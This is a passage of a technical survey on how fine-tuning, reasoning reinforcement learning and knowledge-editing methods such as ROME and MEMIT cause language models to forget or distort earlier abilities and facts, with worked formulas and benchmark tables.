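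Training was also fairly aggressive, with three passes over the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. In the distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, raising the learning rate alone turned a slight loss into a heavy one, so the aggressive training could explain much of the gap. However, nobody has varied data, learning rate and task order together on the same model, and developers' settings differ from model to model.

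Even at a low learning rate, general data meant to protect a model can damage it. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct for one pass over a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general instructions, at a twentieth of the learning rate that Luo and colleagues used. They did this with each of eight public collections of general instructions, and the average over four tests fell from 39.0 to between 35.9 and 38.8. With the worst collection, the score on hard mathematics problems fell by a third, from 23.3 to 15.4, while the score for following instructions fell only from 81.0 to 80.4. With general data that Ding and Wang had generated to resemble the model's original training data, the average was 39.2. They did not train on the medical data alone, so the study doesn't show how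 much damage that data would have done by itself.

Changes outside the target can also be welcome, though one apparent example is hard to interpret. The largest model that Luo and colleagues tested, BLOOMZ-7.1B, preferred the stereotyped version of a sentence about physical appearance 75% of the time before training and 64% afterwards, which they count as a reduction in bias. The figure would move towards 50% if the model became less biased, but also if it became worse at telling sentences apart, and its large losses elsewhere make the second explanation hard to rule out.

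### A recent trade-off

The losses can also be large when a company trains a good model on a small, practical task. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) worked on a common fault in models that operate software tools. For example, when a customer asks in Spanish for gluten-free bread, the model picks the right ordering tool but fills in the item in English, so the order fails. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Spanish requests, then tested it on school mathematics in five languages.

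| Training | Correct tool calls (%) | Mathematics, English (%) | Mathematics, average of five languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 70.8 | 67.2 |
| SFT | 67.4 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 61.3 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| RL | 55.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The model's English score fell by 8.6 points after SFT and hardly fell after RL. Most of the English drop after SFT is not visible in the average across languages, because the SFT model improved slightly in Spanish and Bengali. Its Japanese score fell by 4.8 points.

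The SFT model learned the new task better than the RL model did, so the results don't clearly favor RL. The order of the three trained models on tool calls is exactly the reverse of their order on English mathematics, as one would expect if learning more of the new task simply meant losing more of the old ability. (The paper also reports 66.9% correct tool calls for RL in another comparison, so SFT's lead may be smaller than in the table.) On these figures, a company that cares only about tool calls would choose SFT, but one whose customers also ask for calculations in English might accept less accurate tool calls to keep more of the mathematics.

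### Do larger models forget less?

Luo and colleagues found that forgetting grew with size. They measured it as the relative fall in a test score, averaged over the five stages of training:

FG = average of (score before training − score after stage m) / score before training

On the knowledge exam, FG rose from 9.5% for the BLOOMZ model with 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion. But all the models ended close to the 25% expected from guessing, as Luo and colleagues point out, and the smaller ones had started there too. The smallest model scored 27.2% before fine-tuning and the largest 33.1%. After correcting for lucky guesses, the estimated share of questions each could answer fell from about 3% to zero for the smallest model and from about 11% to about 1% for the largest. Both lost nearly all the knowledge the exam could detect, and the larger one had started with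 more. This experiment therefore can't show whether size makes a model more or less prone to forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues, whose models scored well above chance before the further training, report less forgetting in larger models. The loss from instruction tuning fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion in the general Qwen2.5 models, and from 13.0% to 8.4% in the Coder models. In the s1.1 models it fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. Losses from further pretraining on code showed no steady trend, at 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% as size increased. But the larger models knew more beforehand, and as a share of what each model knew, these losses were about 13%, 13%, 11% and 9%.

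Some of this advantage may come from the measurement. Smaller models guess more often, and the correction for guessing removes too little when the same questions stay hard after training. Even if training changed nothing, a simple calculation for four-option questions gives a leftover error of 4.7 points for a model that can answer half the questions without guessing and 3.8 points for one that can answer 72%. The gap between these errors could explain about half of the 1.8-point difference in the general Qwen2.5 models, but only a small part of the differences in the Coder and s1.1 models. The trend also fails in some subjects. In Harmon and colleagues' knowledge category, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 6.8% of the answers after instruction tuning, while the 14-billion-parameter one lost 23.4%.

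Larger models probably forget a smaller share of what they know under the same kind of training, but size is a weak safeguard compared with the choice of data. The Llama model that lost a third of its score on hard mathematics had 70 billion parameters, more than any model in either of these two studies.

### Is the ability gone or only hidden?

Kotha and others argued in 2024 that fine-tuning mostly changes which task a model takes a prompt to be. Harmon and colleagues summarise this view as a skew in "implicit task inference" that leaves the abilities themselves in place. One way to write the idea is

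P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it treats a prompt as a question and 10% of the time when it treats it as the start of a program. Training on code might reduce the share of prompts that it treats as questions from 95% to 30%. Accuracy would then fall from 86% to 34%, even though the model's ability to answer questions had not changed. Worked examples in the prompt make the task clear, so they should restore most of the lost accuracy.

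Ouyang and colleagues tested every InstructGPT model with and without examples in the prompt, which allows a rough check of whether lower scores came only from misreading the prompt. InstructGPT scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 on the DROP questions without examples but only 1.9 points below with them, so examples recovered most of that loss. They helped much less in the version that had no pretraining text during RL. Its deficit on SQuADv2 was 20.6 points without examples and 17.8 with them, and its deficit in translation hardly shrank either. This comparison can't distinguish a lost ability from a persistent habit, such as replying at length, but in this version the problem was clearly more than a misread prompt.

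Retraining is a stronger test, and the figures from Harmon and colleagues include something close to one. By their estimate, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model could give 76.9% of the answers in the knowledge category, and the instruction-tuned version 57.9%. After a little more training on a small set of reasoning examples, the estimate rose back to 69.0%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model those answers again, which suggests it had probably retained many of them. However, the category includes a counting task that gets easier with step-by-step reasoning, so some of the recovery may come from a new skill.

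In the controlled experiment on "spurious forgetting", a single pass over half of the old examples restored performance on the old task, which supports the same reading. But that model had only just begun to learn the new task, and the artificial-grammar experiment suggests that quick recovery after brief training doesn't guarantee quick recovery after long training.

Luo and colleagues' models ended near chance after five tasks and three passes over the data. The team did not try retraining them on the old material, so we don't know whether a few hundred steps would have brought the knowledge back. For the released models, the evidence suggests that much of the lost knowledge was hidden rather than erased, so a developer who notices the loss can often repair it with little effort. A user who asks an ordinary question gets the wrong answer whether the knowledge is hidden or erased.

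## What does reinforcement learning on reasoning cost a language model?

Reasoning RL has become the usual way to improve a model at mathematics and programming. On the evidence so far, it mostly does less damage than supervised fine-tuning, and many of the released reasoning models that Harmon and colleagues tested gained more correct answers than they lost. But those tests scored only one answer per question, so they would not show that a model had stopped finding solutions it used to find only occasionally. They also covered only text, so they could not show a loss in tasks such as marking an object in a picture.

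### One step of training

Most open experiments on reasoning RL use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. One step works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a run that used 16 answers per problem for most of the training.
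2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward R, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is called the advantage: A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Gradient ascent makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

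Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, write the quantity that training maximises as

average over answers and tokens of min[r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to push r outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, to limit how much one batch of answers can change the model. The last term penalises the model π for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before training. Many recent recipes weaken or drop this penalty to let the model explore more.

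Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardest problems, which the model most needs to learn from, are the most likely to produce a group with no right answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. A problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts produces a right answer in only 15% of groups of 16. Meanwhile, updates from other problems can change the weights that the rare solution depends on.

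### A narrower range of solutions

To find out which problems a model can solve at all, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model (a model before RL) solves problem A on 90% of attempts and problem B on 5%. Its pass@1 is 47.5%, and its pass@64 is about 98% because 64 attempts are nearly always enough to solve B as well. Suppose RL then raises A to 100% and lowers B to zero. Pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@64 falls to 50%. The trained model is already worse than the base model with two attempts, where the base model reaches 54%.

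Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models when they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions trained with GRPO on mathematics. The RL versions did better with few attempts per problem (small k), but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. In their own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

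A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which would make the base models look better than they are. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the school mathematics problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On harder competition problems the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but that is too few problems to support a firm conclusion. The base models also overtook the RL models on code, which is more convincing evidence because a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

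Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the RL models' reasoning was already present in the base models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support for this. The experimenters took 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. They sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29. Yue and colleagues also showed that the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's answers, but those answers came from only two problems, which is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

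Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for the cause of the narrowing. Training on answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of an answer y′ to another problem x′ by approximately

η × A × [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)]

where η is the learning rate. This contains the same kind of dot product that decides whether practising one task helps or harms another, except that both "tasks" are now mathematics problems. To see which way the effect goes, Nguyen and colleagues collected answers from the base model before training and tracked the probability of the correct ones during GRPO. It fell as training went on. Pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Across pairs of checkpoints, a larger drop in the probability of correct answers went with a larger drop in pass@128.

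The table gives their results on Minerva, in per cent.

| Model | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, after GRPO | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 16.8 | 24.0 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 11.6 | 29.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.3 | 15.8 | 49.3 | 50.7 |

With three other tests included, the score with many attempts fell in ten of twelve comparisons. The worst case was the Llama model on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its score with many attempts fell from 48.2% to 25.3%, while its pass@1 rose only from 0.32% to 0.38%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop amounts to about seven problems.

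The damage follows a pattern that Nguyen and colleagues call "winner-take-all". RL can reinforce only the answers the model samples, and the model samples answers in proportion to their current probability. Common solutions are therefore reinforced repeatedly, while rare ones get little reinforcement and are weakened by the interference. For example, the Qwen models initially solved problems either by writing a program or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, and during RL the models gradually stopped writing programs. But writing a program had been more accurate on Minerva, so the models could no longer solve some of the Minerva problems they had solved before.

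A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, did not prevent this when Yue and colleagues tried it. With a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that GRPO uses the wrong form of the penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which barely increases when the trained model stops giving an answer. If a model drops an answer that had a probability of 0.05 and scales up the rest, the penalty is only log(1/0.95), or about 0.05, whereas the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), would be infinite. This explains why the penalty doesn't help, but not why it lowered pass@128.

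How much the narrowing matters depends on how people use the model. RL helps someone who asks once and takes the answer, but it may hurt someone who can check hundreds of answers automatically, for instance by running code against tests. It may also hurt a developer who plans more RL, because training can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces. The usual measures of forgetting mostly miss this loss. A question that the model answered correctly on 5% of attempts will usually count as wrong both before and after training, so losing it barely changes Retention.

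### Can longer training find new solutions?

Other researchers report that RL does more than rearrange what a model could already do. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a 2025 study called ProRL argues that prolonged RL can let a model solve some problems that its base version failed on even with extensive sampling.

*Scaling Up RL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using roughly 16,000 GPU hours. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The gain on logic puzzles is interesting because a model has probably seen much less of them in pretraining than of ordinary mathematics.

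Longer training can also stop producing gains. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With 16 answers per problem, another 535 steps moved its mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0 and its logic puzzle score from 61.3 to 61.5. With 512 answers per problem, 191 steps raised both to about 63, but took longer (174 hours against 134). A larger group of answers is more likely to include a rare solution. One with a probability of one in a thousand appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 and in 40% of groups of 512.

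Liu and colleagues conclude that some supposed limits of RL come from sampling too few answers. However, the gains are small, and their statistical comparison uses single attempts, so it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues had earlier tried a smaller increase, from 8 to 32 answers, and the base model still eventually overtook the RL model.

The two sides may be studying different kinds of problem. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a controlled study from 2025, reports real gains at pass@128 only when pretraining covered the task thinly and the RL problems lie at the edge of what the model can do. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily.

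They may also mean different things by "a new ability". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions that it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the problem on 0.08% of attempts, and its pass@128 is about 10%. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem on 36% of attempts and its pass@128 is practically 100%. By the usual test, the problem has become solvable, although the model has learned no new steps.

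Cai and colleagues compared ordinary RL with an assisted version on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the assisted version, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then applied GRPO. They went through these steps three times. Average pass@256 fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL and rose by 9.8 points with the assisted version.

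The figure of −0.5 combines widely varying results. On average across the three tests, ordinary RL raised pass@256 by 14.2 points in Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 14.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Whether ordinary RL narrows a model's abilities therefore depends heavily on the model. The gains from the assisted version are weaker evidence about RL itself, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found.

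The same training run can also make a model solve some problems it used to fail and fail others it used to solve. Cai and colleagues' base models had failed on 538 problems in 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable after the assisted training. But the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which means that 38 problems the base models had solved were now unsolved. Some of the gains and losses must be chance, since problems close to the limit are solved in one set of 256 attempts and not in the next.

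Researchers still debate whether RL teaches new abilities, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). The paper also mentions that starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL without any training, which favours the sceptics. The evidence for narrowing is strong in models of up to 32 billion parameters on well-covered subjects such as school and competition mathematics. It is harder to find out whether the same happens in the largest commercial models, because the comparison needs the model from before RL, which developers rarely release.

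### Abilities that the reward leaves out

Phan and colleagues studied how training a model on one subject affects its performance on others. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles both images and text, only on reasoning problems with images, without a KL penalty. In their first experiments, performance on a perception task dropped by 7%, and the model fell behind the original after about 100 iterations. The table shows some of the scores from their main comparison.

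| Test | Before | After reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the part of an image that a request describes (LISA) | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| Questions about photographs taken by blind people (VizWiz) | 50.8 | 62.5 |
| General questions about images (MMBench) | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Questions about science diagrams (AI2D) | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 26.3 | 40.7 |

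Seven of the nine scores that Phan and colleagues report went up, including some for tasks that require little reasoning, although the researchers stress the forgetting. The one large loss was in marking image regions, a task for which long reasoning seems to be of little use. When the researchers rewarded the model for thinking before it marked a region, it soon cut its reasoning from several hundred characters to a few dozen or fewer.

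Answer formatting can make RL look more harmful or more helpful than it is. Vision-R1-7B, one of the released reasoning models in the same comparison, scored 0 on the science diagrams. That test is multiple choice, so random guessing would do better, and the model was almost certainly failing to answer in the required format. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6% on a multiple-choice science test before training and about 60% after RL, and much of that rise probably came from learning to answer in the required format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from a short RL run to formatting, with a modest improvement in reasoning if training continues.

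Losses in perception also depend on what the developer rewards besides reasoning. MiMo-VL-7B-RL stayed close to its starting point on the perception tests where other reasoning models fell behind. Phan and colleagues think this is because its developers trained it with a mixture of rewards that went beyond mathematics and reasoning, but the developers have not published the details.

The same applies to following instructions, which Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct often failed to do after training that included RL on mathematics. The model in *Scaling Up RL* got 18.1% better at following instructions, but its training included 10,000 prompts that tested this skill, such as a request for an essay with three paragraphs. This shows that reasoning RL and instruction following are compatible, but not what happens to instruction following when training doesn't reward it.

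Rewarding a skill does not always protect it, either. The NVIDIA team included programming problems from the start, yet the model's coding score dropped sharply midway through the run and recovered only after they reset part of the training procedure. Later, soon after they added the instruction prompts, the answers suddenly grew much longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop. The team then penalized answers that did not end properly.

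Evidence on factual reliability and safety is more indirect. Phan and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that reasoning models more often present false statements as fact (hallucinate) and are more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. None of the nine tests in their own main comparison measures hallucination or vulnerability to jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't show how large or lasting these losses are.

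GRPO suggests a reason why a model might become less likely to admit ignorance. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Suppose 2 of 16 answers are lucky guesses. Each has an advantage of 2.65, while each of the other 14, including any admissions of ignorance, has an advantage of −0.38. The update therefore favours guessing. This results from the usual reward and not from RL as such, since a developer could give wrong answers a lower reward than admissions of ignorance.

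A set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so the reward neither favours nor punishes refusing them. Any loss of refusals would therefore have to come from interference. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that safety scores fell after fine-tuning on arithmetic, which is some evidence that this can happen.

### Why small losses may add up

The evidence that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning comes mainly from experiments that trained models on one task, or on a few in sequence. The finding might not hold for long reasoning runs, which differ from those experiments.

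The limits on each update apply only to the training problems. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how far the model's probabilities moved outside the range that clipping is supposed to enforce. These violations stayed steady throughout training on problems in the current batch but kept growing on other problems. Each update's effect on answers outside the batch also increased over time, so late steps may do more harm than early ones.

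The reference model can also change during training. *Scaling Up RL* found that the KL penalty gradually came to dominate training and held back further improvement, so the reference model was replaced several times with a recent copy of the model being trained. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, however far the model has already moved from the original.

Several training stages that each do little damage may do a lot together. Damage to a well-learned ability grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so eight equal moves in the same harmful direction would do 64 times the damage of one, while eight at right angles to each other would do about eight times as much. This is an inference from an approximation that holds only for small changes, and real training would presumably fall between the two cases.

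Direct evidence on long RL runs is weak. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, trained models with RL on one of three subjects (code, mathematics or common sense) and tested them on the other two. Scores on the other two subjects began to fall rapidly once the models' written reasoning had peaked in length and started to shrink, and kept falling as training continued. But the paper shows this mainly in a single graph, and it lists different models in its method and its results. A better test would train one copy of a model with RL and another with supervised fine-tuning, each for thousands of steps, run the same unrelated tests on both throughout training, and compare the copies at equal skill on the new task.

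## Can one fact be changed without disturbing others?

Knowledge editing alters a single fact through a calculated change to one or a few weight matrices. It is meant to avoid the collateral damage of further training. In tests, the edited model nearly always gives the new answer, but it often fails to infer what follows from the new fact, and it can lose other facts about the same subject.

### A layer as a memory

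The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The feed-forward step in each layer of a transformer has two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into Wk, which the network adds to its running result. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory, in which k is a key that identifies the subject and Wk is a value that holds information about that subject.

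To find the layers that matter, they used a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal vector to its recorded value and see how much of the lost probability returns.

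Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward steps had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the network processes the end of its name.

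### How ROME writes a new fact

Suppose an engineer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME computes a key and a value before changing any weights. To get the key, k\*, it runs the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors k at the name's last token. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's normal output. A KL penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same sort of thing.

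The last step changes W so that k\* retrieves v\*. Many matrices would do this, and ROME takes the one that adds the least squared error on the keys already stored:

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, measures how strongly keys point in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the change along directions that many keys share. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it is called a "rank-one" update.

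Applying the new matrix to any other key k shows how much the edit disturbs it:

change in output for k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\* · C⁻¹k) / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the change the engineer wanted for the subject. The fraction is the overlap between the two keys after correction by C, and it equals 1 for the edited key. Every other key receives the same change, scaled by its overlap with the edited key.

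The two-weight network used earlier to illustrate interference has weights (1, 0), and its output for the key (0.6, 0.8) must change from 0.6 to 0. In this example, the stored keys lie mostly along the first coordinate, and C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.067, 0.8), and the update gives the weights (0.94, −0.71). The table compares this with the smallest possible update, which ignores C and gives (0.64, −0.48).

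| Key | Output before | After the smallest update | After ROME's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited key (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Key in a common direction (1, 0) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Key in a rare direction (0, 1) | 0 | −0.48 | −0.71 |

The correction cuts the disturbance to the common key from 0.36 to 0.06 but raises it for the rare key. This is a sensible trade-off if the model will mostly process text like the Wikipedia sample.

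ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, replaces the single key with a matrix K of all the subjects' keys, and the single error with a matrix R of all the remaining errors:

change in W = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

Here C also includes a weight that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. The first layer makes about a sixth of the required change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes the rest. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases, but the score for leaving similar subjects unchanged fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual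 and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that this score declines steadily under both methods when edits are made one after another.

### Consequences that do not follow

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. Several of its other answers should also change, while others should stay the same.

| Question | Before | After |
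|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
| What office does Rishi Sunak hold? | Chancellor | Prime minister |
| Who is married to Boris Johnson? | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson |
| Who was prime minister in 2020? | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson |
| Who is the president of France? | Emmanuel Macron | Emmanuel Macron |

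Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for the other changes that should follow from an edit. ROME does not handle even the third question, because it stores a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that storing it in both directions takes two edits.

The second question takes two steps, or "hops": from the country to its prime minister, and from the prime minister to a spouse. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on questions with two to four hops. They used only chains in which GPT-J could recall each fact separately. Some edits were invented, and others were real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table gives their results for GPT-J, in per cent. MEND is a method that trains a second network to turn gradients into local edits.

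| Edits | Method | Recalls every single fact in the chain | Answers the multi-hop question | The same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | None | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Invented | ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| Invented | MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Invented | MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Real | None | 100 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Real | ROME | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| Real | MEMIT | 98.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
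| Real | MEND | 98.5 | 16.0 | 38.2 |

The scoring is lenient because a model only has to answer one of three wordings of the question correctly. After the real changes, a model edited with ROME could recall almost all the facts it needed but could combine them in only 0.3% of cases.

The way ROME works suggests a reason. The edit takes effect when the network processes the last token of the subject's name (here, "United Kingdom"). The question about the spouse uses "British", so it may produce a key that hardly overlaps with the edited one. Even if the network does retrieve Sunak, it does so partway through its layers, perhaps after the ones that would have recalled his wife. With written reasoning, the model can write "Rishi Sunak" and then process the name from the first layer, which fits the higher scores in the last column.

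In other questions, such as "Who leads the country where Big Ben stands?", the edited fact comes second and its subject is not named. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores questions separately by whether the edited fact comes first or second, and also checks whether the model still answers the unedited step correctly.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a broader benchmark, RippleEdits. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then correctly answer who Carminowe's sibling is, what Prince's siblings do for a living, and who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are. It should give the same answers when a question uses the name "Prince Roger Nelson". It should also still name his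 other sibling, Tyka Nelson, and his mother.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, yet average accuracy after editing was 38% to 66%. Models almost always answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, but did much worse on the logical consequences of an edit, especially for popular subjects. With ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of the questions about logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them.

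In a sample of 200 failures, a LLaMA model edited with ROME gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases, no answer (such as "unknown") in 45%, and a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. LLaMA did 29 points better on average when the experimenters left its weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. It could evidently work out many of the consequences when the prompt stated the fact, so the failures come largely from the edit rather than from the model's ability to reason.

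The old fact can also resurface after an edit. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested 50 successful MEMIT edits to a Llama 2 chat model by having GPT-4 converse with it about related topics. The model reverted to the original answer in 38% of the conversations. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model's answers became confused once the conversation reached his work as a biologist. In 78% of the conversations its replies included obviously false statements, though a small chat model produces some of those without any editing.

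The edits also worked less often when Ma and colleagues changed the prompt. A Llama model edited with ROME gave the new answer to 99.9% of the original prompts and 74.7% of the rephrased ones. The rate fell to 21.3% when a passage about the subject came before the question and the question used a pronoun instead of the subject's name.

### Facts that move when they should not

How much an edit seems to disturb other facts depends on which facts researchers check. Meng and colleagues created a test called CounterFact, which pairs each false statement to be inserted with ten prompts about similar subjects. For example, if an edit makes the model place Paris outside France, the model should still place Marseille in France. The table shows their results for single edits to GPT-J, in per cent.

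| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, rephrased | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. But the last column is a lenient test of locality, because a similar subject counts as unaffected if the true answer is still more probable than the inserted one. The probability of "France" for Marseille could fall from 90% to 10% and the edit would still pass, as long as the inserted country stayed below 10%.

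An older test, zsRE, is weaker still because it measures damage on a randomly chosen fact. Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL lowered the score on these unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%, while the score for similar subjects in CounterFact fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues say that zsRE is not a sensitive measure of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects.

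The formula predicts the most damage to other facts about the edited subject, which neither test measures. All facts about Prince share roughly the same key, so their overlap is close to 1 and each receives nearly the full change. Little protects them except the KL penalty on "Prince is a". RippleEdits does cover these facts, for instance with a question about Prince's mother after an edit to his siblings. After ROME edits, GPT-2 models still answered 37.6% of these questions correctly, and LLaMA answered 20.6% correctly for popular subjects. With the "Imagine that" prompt, which changes no weights, LLaMA scored 78.0% on the same test. The new fact therefore causes some of the loss by confusing the model, but the edit to the weights causes most of it.

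The shared key causes another problem when someone edits several facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and headquarters. Both edits have the same key but need different values. One method, MEMIT-Merge, looks for a single value that produces both answers. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that a model edited this way recalls the facts in the wording used for the edit but fails when a user asks a question or gives an instruction.

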